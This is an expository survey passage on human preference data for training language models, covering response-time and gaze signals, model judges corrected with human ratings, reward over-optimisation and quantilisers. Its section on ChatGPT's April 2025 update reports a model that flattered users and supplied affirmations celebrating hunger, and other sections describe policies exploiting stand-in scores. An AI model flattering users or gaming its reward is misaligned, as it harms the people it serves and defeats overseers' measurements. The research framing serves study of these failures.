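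*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to a learner that must adapt to a new type of person from a few examples. It proves that the learner cannot always do this from choices alone, but that adding response times can make it possible.

Real response times have been less useful for language models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict larger score gaps for choices that the same person made faster, which avoids comparing fast readers with slow ones. With simulated times, the method matched Bradley–Terry training while using only 61% to 83% as much data. Real times from MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowd workers, did not help. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured the link between time and strength of preference.

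Four judges compared each pair in MultiPref, and their agreement was a better signal of preference strength. Training with this signal raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, a project that normally collects one judgement per pair would have to pay for three more.

Asking people to state the strength of their preferences raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, but stated strength does carry some information. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they chose the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

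### Mouse movements and gaze

Where people look is also related to what they choose. In the experiment with tilted bars, an extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in quality. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at a bar they already favoured. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people judging chatbot responses and found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected ones.

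*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while crowd workers talked to chatbots. On 695 pairs of responses, models given only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze alone 61%. Gaze helped mainly with short responses, because people have to scroll through long ones with the mouse.

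The 64% may be too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test examples. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models. On a model judge's ten-point scale, training on predictions from mouse data improved the responses by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone.

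These signals could supply many more judgements than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which only 1% to 3% of chatbot users click. But the model learns to predict what people chose, so it will also learn to miss any errors they missed.

### Helping judges notice more

The remedy for hidden differences that follows most directly from Xing's model is to make them easier to see. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each response so that people read to the end. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave annotators a list of qualities to look for in each example. Such a list can direct attention to important details, but it also makes the labels depend on what its writers considered important.

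An AI assistant could point out possible errors for a person to check. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge without help. Xing proposes experiments to test whether AI assistance, more time or better access to information would make comparisons more informative, but has not run them.

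## Cheap scores and model judges corrected with a few human ratings

A stand-in for human ratings can score every output at almost no cost, so people only need to rate a small sample to correct it. The stand-in is often a model judge, a language model that evaluates outputs. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use model judges to compare models, supply rewards for training and filter synthetic data.

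Engineers use the human ratings in different ways depending on their goal. To steer a generator towards better outputs, they need a score for each output, so they fit a function that predicts human ratings from cheap scores. If the cheap scores miss something that affects human ratings, the function can't capture it however many ratings they collect, and this limits how much steering can improve the outputs. To measure a system's average quality, engineers only need to estimate how far the average cheap score or model judge's rating is from the average human rating. Anything the cheap scores miss then only raises the number of human ratings needed.

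### Fitting a combination of cheap scores

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, introduce MARTINI, a method that steers a generator with several cheap scores at once. For images, one score might measure how well a picture matches its prompt and another how attractive it looks. The method has three steps:

1. People rate or rank a small set of the generator's outputs.
2. The learner computes the cheap scores of the same outputs and fits a function that predicts the human ratings from them. The function can be a weighted sum or a small neural network.
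3. The engineer freezes this function and uses it to guide the generator as it produces new outputs. The generator's parameters stay the same, and people rate nothing further.

The ideal result has the same form as the best policy in the standard recipe, and stronger steering corresponds to a smaller β. MARTINI replaces the true score with the fitted function.

The method assumes that the cheap scores contain the relevant information, but it assumes no formula for how the true score depends on the output itself. The fitted function does not have to rise with every cheap score, because people may prefer an output that does worse on all of them. For example, the sharpest and most colourful pictures might look artificial.

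### The information floor

For numerical ratings, Sargood and colleagues proved that the error of any combination splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = floor + misfit

The floor is the average variance of the true score among outputs with the same cheap scores. The misfit is the average squared distance between the fitted function and the best possible prediction from the cheap scores.

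Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and the cheap scores explain 60% of it, so the floor is 0.4. Suppose also that the best prediction is a weighted sum of four cheap scores plus a constant, so the learner has five numbers to fit. With n exact ratings, the misfit is about 0.4 × 5/n.

| Human ratings | Misfit | Total error | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.063 | 0.463 | $42 |
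| 256 | 0.008 | 0.408 | $333 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.4002 | $13,000 |

After a few hundred ratings, the project would do better to spend its money on another cheap score. A new score that explained a quarter of the remaining variance would lower the floor to 0.3. A more flexible function can reduce the error from a wrong parametric form, but it would not lower the floor, because any function gives the same prediction for two outputs with identical cheap scores.

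Steering by a combination that has reached the floor can still be useful. If the steering is weak, the formulas imply that it raises the average true score 60% as much as steering by the true score would at the same strength. Strong steering can cause over-optimisation, which the next section covers.

Rankings add another error. MARTINI fits them with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. Suppose the cheap scores predict a gap of 2 between two outputs, but the true gap is 0 in half of such pairs and 4 in the other half. People then pick the output with the higher predicted score 50% of the time in the first half and 98% in the second, or 74% overall, so the fitted gap is 1.05 instead of 2. More rankings do not remove this error. Stronger steering would make up for it if every gap shrank by the same factor, but the factor depends on how much the true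 gaps vary.

### Experiments without human raters

None of the MARTINI experiments used human ratings. For text, the "true" score measured how predictable the output was to another language model, and the cheap scores included a grammar score and a measure of word variety. For images, the true score came from a seven-billion-parameter reward model, and the cheap scores came from four smaller models. The table shows how far the average true score was from its target, so lower is better. The two tasks use different units.

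| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| Best single cheap score, chosen using numerical ratings | 25.6 | 2.6 |
| MARTINI with numerical ratings | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| MARTINI with rankings | 17.2 | 1.7 |

The text experiment used 256 numerical ratings or 256 rankings of eight outputs. Steering by the best single cheap score made the text worse than no steering, while MARTINI closed about a fifth of the gap. For images, 32 numerical ratings or 128 rankings were enough to close most of the gap.

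The image results are less impressive than they look. They cover only the seven of 19 image tasks where the researchers could estimate the target reliably. The researchers also used the true score to choose each method's steering strength, which a project with only 32 ratings could not do. On one measure of closeness to the target, a plain average of the four cheap scores did better than weights fitted to 32 ratings.

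In a third experiment, Sargood and colleagues fitted five easily computed scores to real laboratory measurements of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, then used the fitted scores to steer a model that predicts where each molecule sits. On 186 new cases, steering raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 61.8% to 64.5%. Accuracy improved, but the share of physically valid predictions fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

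The rankings in the text and image experiments came from a simulated judge that made errors exactly as the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Sargood and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested the method on other rankings. Real people might use different links, miss errors or disagree with one another, and any of these could bias the fit.

*AutoMetrics* (2025) generates automatic metrics for a new task from about 80 human-labelled examples. Their rank correlation with human ratings was up to 33.4% higher than that of existing methods. In one test with software agents, optimising such a metric improved results at least as much as optimising a score that a program could verify. The paper warns that some metrics match the ratings only by coincidence, and recommends that experts remove them.

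### Rubrics and written principles

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity, on which a model judge scores each output. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model picks the response that better follows a list of written principles, and its picks replace some human labels. Both approaches shift people's effort from judging outputs to writing down what they want. They assume that the true score depends only on the listed qualities, so anything else people care about becomes part of the floor.

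In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten model judges, each with its own rubric. They used 2,000 questions and answers, keeping a fifth for testing. A language model rated each answer in the role of a character chosen at random from a set of 14, which included a child, a professor and a chief executive.

| Method | Share of variance explained |
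|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Plain average of ten judges | 50% |
| Fitted combination | 58% |

Most of the gain came from using ten judges instead of one. Fitting a straight line to the scores reached 54%, so the more flexible function added only four percentage points.

Part of the unexplained 42% was disagreement between the characters. A fitted combination explained about 70% of the variance in the average rating of all 14 characters. For single characters, the figure ranged from 44% for the child to 69% for the student. A learner that does not know who gave a rating cannot predict the part of it that depends on the rater, however good its rubrics are.

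Fitting also made the system more robust to badly calibrated judges. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the fitted combinations stayed fairly stable. Distorted ratings from the simulated people did more damage. When half of these people avoided extreme scores, the fitted combination explained less than 40% of the variance.

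The fit gave very little weight to the judge that checked for harm, possibly because few answers to ordinary questions are harmful, so the harm score hardly helps to predict ratings. A policy trained on such a combination of scores could neglect safety even though people care about it. Including harmful answers in the rated sample or setting a separate minimum score for safety can reduce this risk.

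### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use predictions of unknown quality to estimate an average. Applied to a model judge, the simplest version is

estimate = judge's average on many outputs + average (human − judge) gap on a few

Suppose a model judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.4 out of 10. People then rate 100 other answers chosen at random, and their ratings average 0.6 below the judge's ratings of the same answers. The corrected estimate is 6.8. Because the answers people rated were chosen at random, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

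The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much the gap between human and judge ratings varies. Suppose both ratings have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.7. The variance of the gap is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, so 60 human ratings with the judge give the same precision as 100 without it. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the gap is 1.2, so ignoring the judge would be better.

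Later versions avoid this problem by multiplying the judge's ratings by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate is still right on average for any fixed λ, because the weighted ratings cancel. In this example, the best λ equals the correlation, and the variance falls to

1 − correlation²

At a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.51, so using the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by 49%. The table's figures apply when the judge rates enough outputs to make its own average almost exact.

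| Correlation | Human ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 182 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 150 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 102 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 38 |

When a judge explains 60% of the variance, steering with MARTINI cannot capture the other 40%. Estimating an average does not have this limit, because the unexplained part cancels out as the number of human ratings grows. With the judge, 80 human ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 without it, and further ratings keep improving the estimate. However, the method corrects only the average and does not show which answers the judge overrated, so it cannot guide a generator.

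### Real ratings of translations

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the correction on real human ratings of machine translations. They used six datasets, each with 11 to 17 translation systems, and treated the full set of human ratings as the truth. In each trial, they kept the human ratings for 20 to 200 source texts and used only automatic scores for another 800.

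Confidence intervals based on a model judge alone were narrow, but they contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals corrected with a few human ratings contained it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on human ratings alone.

When people compare two systems, the saving depends instead on the correlation between the human and automatic score differences on the same text. A negative correlation also works, because λ can be negative, so a judge that reliably prefers the worse translation is as useful as one that reliably prefers the better one.

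Rating the two systems on the same texts can reduce the number of labels needed by as much as using a judge with a correlation of 0.7. On three of the six datasets, giving the systems different texts would have more than doubled the variance of the corrected estimate. On the other three, it would have raised the variance by 11% to 33%.

The formulas are less reliable for very small samples because the learner has to estimate λ from the same few human ratings. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test could then give too many false positives. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

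### The factor-of-two bound

A judge's correlation with human ratings is limited when it rates a model better than itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, no matter how many outputs it rates.

The theorem applies when each output is either right or wrong and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. The judge must agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. People label a random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased. The method treats the judge as a black box, so it cannot use a question's content to predict where the judge will err. Under these conditions, the squared correlation is at most 0.5.

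The rate at which a judge agrees with the truth does not by itself show how useful the judge is. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time. In a favourable case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also flags 100 correct ones. Half of its flags are then false, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44. A judge that approves every answer also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information and so do not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

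The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can help, but Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has the same limit under a similar condition.

The theorem often does not cover comparisons between chatbots, because a model's true score is then its win rate, which is about 50% for an average model, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The correlation still limits the saving. If comparisons split evenly and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, the correlation is 2 × agreement − 1. With 85% agreement, the correlation is 0.7, which saves 49% of the labels. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, which would save only 10% to 31%.

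Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons of chatbots. With yes-or-no verdicts, this maximum was below half except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often much smaller. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it still matters when a new model is better than every available judge.

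An uncorrected judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong and approves the models' wrong answers, because it makes the same mistakes. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

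A project can avoid the bound if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the project has enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also applies to human judges, so if crowd workers are no more accurate than the model, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' labels.

### How many human reviews to buy

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the variance formula to plan how many human reviews a study needs. An evaluator first calculates the number needed without a judge, then reduces it based on the judge's expected accuracy.

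Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and the judge explains 70% of the variance in human ratings (a correlation of 0.84). By the formula, the study would need 65 human reviews if the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 93 if it rates only 400, and 60 even with unlimited judge ratings. At an hour per review and Mercor's average rate of $86, reducing 200 reviews to 65 would save about $11,600.

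The plan depends on a pilot study to estimate the judge's accuracy. If the pilot suggests that the judge explains 70% but it really explains only 50%, the 65 reviews combined with the judge would be only as precise as about 126 reviews without it. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the study might miss a difference it was designed to detect.

Evaluators can also send more human reviews to areas where the judge is weak. In one of Kim's examples, a judge rates 500 outputs of each of two kinds and explains 80% of the variance for the first kind and 30% for the second. The plan with the fewest reviews uses 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total, while an even split would need about 101. The reduction never exceeded 13% in the cases Kim examined. But differences between areas can be large. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and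 models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement.

People also have to rate some outputs to find out how reliable a judge is. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects these outputs by drawing 20 random subsets and measuring how well the judge agrees with other language models on each one. People then rate the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. The estimated reliability had an average error 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and people had to rate 32.5% fewer outputs for the same accuracy. On a medical dataset, this saved up to $1,042 in expert time. The method works only if the judge's agreement with other models varies across subsets in a similar way to its agreement with people.

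### Modelling the judge's mistakes

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models how a judge errs, which prediction-powered inference does not. It uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it wrongly flags good ones, then uses these rates to certify that a model fails less often than a chosen limit.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. The judge would flag 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of the outputs from a model exactly at the limit. If the evaluator knew these error rates exactly and the judge rated 10,000 outputs, a model with a true failure rate of about 24% could pass at the usual 5% risk of error.

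In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. If people label 100 outputs and find 25 failures, the estimates are so uncertain that a typical model needs a failure rate of about 19% or lower to pass. Testing the model on the 100 human labels alone would require about 18%. The 10,000 judge ratings therefore help very little, because the shortage of human labels that limited how well the evaluator could measure the model now limits how well they can measure the judge. Feng and colleagues found this gap in all the practical methods they tested. Methods based on prediction-powered inference usually detected safe models more often than their own method, but gave less information about how the judge errs.

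*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range based on the human labels. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate more precise, because it prevents a few unusual labels from producing an extreme result. The basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated confident and uncertain verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The factor-of-two theorem does not apply because the estimate is biased. A badly chosen range could make the result misleading.

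### Agreement depends on who gives the ratings

All of these methods treat the human ratings as the truth, so the result depends on whose ratings they use. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model judge with a group of three experts and a group of five crowd workers who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries.

The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. By the squared-correlation rule, it could save about 30% of expert ratings but less than 0.2% of crowd ratings. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd workers stayed near zero.

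One crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which news article they were reading, and the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' ratings. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's ratings did.

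Both groups would have passed a standard check for consistency between raters. This check measures whether people in a group agree with one another, not whether they are judging the intended quality. Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variance in the ratings comes from the systems under comparison. If almost none does, the ratings cannot be used to rank those systems.

It is unclear why the groups differed, because the experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, while the crowd workers rated them once and alone. The study also covers only one dataset, because few datasets keep the ratings of separate groups. Correcting the same judge with each group's ratings could give two different estimates of a system's quality, each statistically valid for its own group. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose judgement should count before collecting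 any ratings.

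## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the over-optimisation of stand-in scores

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a stand-in score that takes almost no effort to collect. People who tried this version before its release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

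### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by rating its responses on a weighted mix of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

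A new signal can change which response scores highest even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins 1.3 to 1.15. If they count 1.5 times as much, the flattering answer wins 2.05 to 1.9. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

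The new version generally did well on the standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial responded positively. But the trial used thumbs ratings as one of its measures, so it partly tested the model on the same kind of signal used to train it. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

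OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. In a test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

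### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had added, what its tests had found and that the new model was more sycophantic, but the cause is less certain. In its first account, OpenAI said without hedging that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it called its explanation an early assessment. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings had probably made the shift larger. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

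Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this explanation. OpenAI also did not publish how the model's behaviour changed during training, so outsiders cannot tell whether using less of the same signal would have helped.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some versions to volunteers first. These steps would improve the checks on a finished model. OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the feedback, which would change the training target.

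### A true score that rises and then falls

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the stand-in score but lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a simulated judge because asking people often enough would have cost too much. The judge, a reward model with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the judge to measure the true score.

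They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in the standard recipe but without the KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest stand-in score. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in true score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − γ log d)

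The fitted number α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and γ sets how strongly errors in the stand-in score reduce it. Both can differ between the two methods. If α is 1 and γ is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL distance is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. Choosing from about 22,000 responses raises the KL distance to 9 and lowers the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

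Random error in the stand-in score would not normally produce this fall. If the true scores and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response with a stand-in score 4 points above average is expected to have a true score 2 points above average. The true score rises half as fast as the stand-in score, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the stand-in score's errors have to get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model also gives high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

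Larger reward models had a smaller γ and allowed more optimisation before the true score peaked. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, which would cost $2,600 at $1.30 each. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the judge's choices little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same labels four times didn't help.

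The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. In course slides on training from human feedback, Lambert writes that the same shape recurs in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

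### How many labels support how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain of any policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the learner finds the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is typically no more than σ√(2 log N) above the average.

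If σ is 1 and p is 1%, the second limit is 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. Multiplying the labelling cost by 100, from $13,000 to $1.3 million, raises the ceiling by only about a third. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since increasing the KL distance beyond about 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons, or 9.9 with a million, cannot raise the ceiling. Nobody can measure p directly, so it is easier to use the rule to scale up an existing KL budget than to set the first one.

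Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the simulated judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, while curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. Their formula gives an upper limit that levels off, so it does not predict how far the true score falls when a policy goes past the peak.

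### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicts how well it withstands optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of model judges, with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes standing in for human raters. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with this model more often on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched tests.

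The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, losing an average of 130 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses, compared with 60 for the other policies. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. In one test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

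The simulated human also missed flaws. In one setting, it rated a policy highly even though 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare stories from the best policies in two settings. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the story from the setting where the judges answered at once, which is an inconclusive result.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that nearly all studies of over-optimisation use simulated judges, because people are too expensive and too slow to rate a policy throughout its training. These studies therefore leave out the error that arises when people's ratings differ from what is good for them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, every label matched the true score exactly, so more labels made the reward model better. But a thumbs-up can reward an answer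 that pleases the user now and harms them later. If this happens consistently, collecting more thumbs ratings only makes the learner better at predicting what pleases users in the moment.

### PACE: a forecast before optimisation

The curves above come from policies that researchers had already optimised. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the first part of the curve in advance. In their method, PACE, several people rate each output in a sample, and the engineer computes the stand-in score of the same outputs. The forecast is

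gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

where K is the KL distance. A measures how closely the human ratings follow the stand-in score:

A = √2 × correlation × standard deviation of human quality

A correlation of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give an A of about 0.3. B corrects for curvature and, in simple cases, is negative when human ratings level off among the outputs with the highest stand-in scores. Two stand-in scores can therefore have different forecasts even if their correlation with human ratings is the same.

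Suppose A is 0.3, B is −0.5 and K is 0.1. The first term is 0.3 × 0.316 = 0.095 and the second is −0.05, so the forecast gain is about 0.045. An engineer who looked only at the correlation would expect more than twice as much. The formula peaks at a KL distance of 0.09 and returns to zero at 0.36, but Choi and colleagues warn against taking it literally. The formula is an approximation for small K, and a negative B shows that the gain is starting to level off.

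Repeated ratings make the human target less noisy. On one set of summaries, a second expert rating per item cut the average error in B by about 30%. Rating 300 outputs a second time would cost $390 at $1.30 each.

To test the forecasts, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in existing datasets. They then reweighted the other 70% to favour items with high stand-in scores and measured how much the average human rating rose. The table shows results at a KL distance of 0.1. Each dataset has its own rating scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

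| Outputs and stand-in score | Actual gain | Error, first term only | Error, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The full forecast was off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. Some standard curve-fitting methods did about as well with the same ratings, so PACE's main advantage is that it summarises the result in two numbers.

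Real training was harder to predict. Choi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model with DPO on 968 pairs ranked by one reward model, and used a second reward model in place of people. The policy gained 0.021 on average, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have gained at the same KL distance. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly smaller than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain. The researchers estimated the policy's gain by reweighting stored responses and did not test new ones.

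PACE also covers only very gentle optimisation. A KL distance of 0.1 is equivalent to raising the probability of one of two possible responses from 50% to 72%. Even choosing the better of two random responses gives a KL distance of 0.19, which is outside the range that Choi and colleagues checked. PACE also forecasts only what the raters were asked to judge. If the raters had judged ChatGPT's answers by how pleasant they were to read, PACE could have forecast a gain from flattery.

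### KL penalties and early stopping

An engineer who knows that a stand-in score is imperfect can still use it but optimise it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a stand-in score will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about the true one. If optimisation is limited enough, a stand-in score with even a little of that information can be useful.

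The KL penalty in the standard recipe is one such limit. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the policy has moved too far. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whichever limit was used. At the same distance, the penalty allowed a higher stand-in score but not a higher true score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

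Both methods require someone to choose the stopping point. To choose it, people would have to compare outputs from successive versions of the policy, and estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, or $3,100 per version. Stopping too soon also limits how much the policy improves. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty, the peak rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest.

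### Quantilisers

A KL limit restricts the average change in a policy, so it can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare, harmful output. Quantilisers limit the increase for every output. Jessica Taylor proposed them at MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser ranks outputs from a base distribution, such as the reference policy, by stand-in score and picks at random from the top fraction q. An engineer could approximate one by generating 100 responses and choosing at random among the ten with the highest scores.

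With q at 10%, a quantiliser produces any given output at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so the expected harm from errors that the stand-in score doesn't reflect is also at most ten times as high. With q at 1%, both limits are 100 times.

Suppose the reference policy produces a disastrous response once in 10,000 attempts, and each one does 1,000 points of harm that the stand-in score omits. The expected hidden harm is 0.1 points per response. The table adds invented stand-in scores to show the trade-off.

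| Outputs sampled | Average stand-in score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Top 10% | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Top 1% | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Sampling from the top 10%, as a quantiliser with q at 10% does, gives the best guarantee here. A system that always took the maximum might produce the disastrous response every time, whereas the quantiliser produces it at most 0.1% of the time. The quantiliser's KL distance from the reference policy is about 2.3, and another policy at the same distance could produce the disastrous response 32% of the time.

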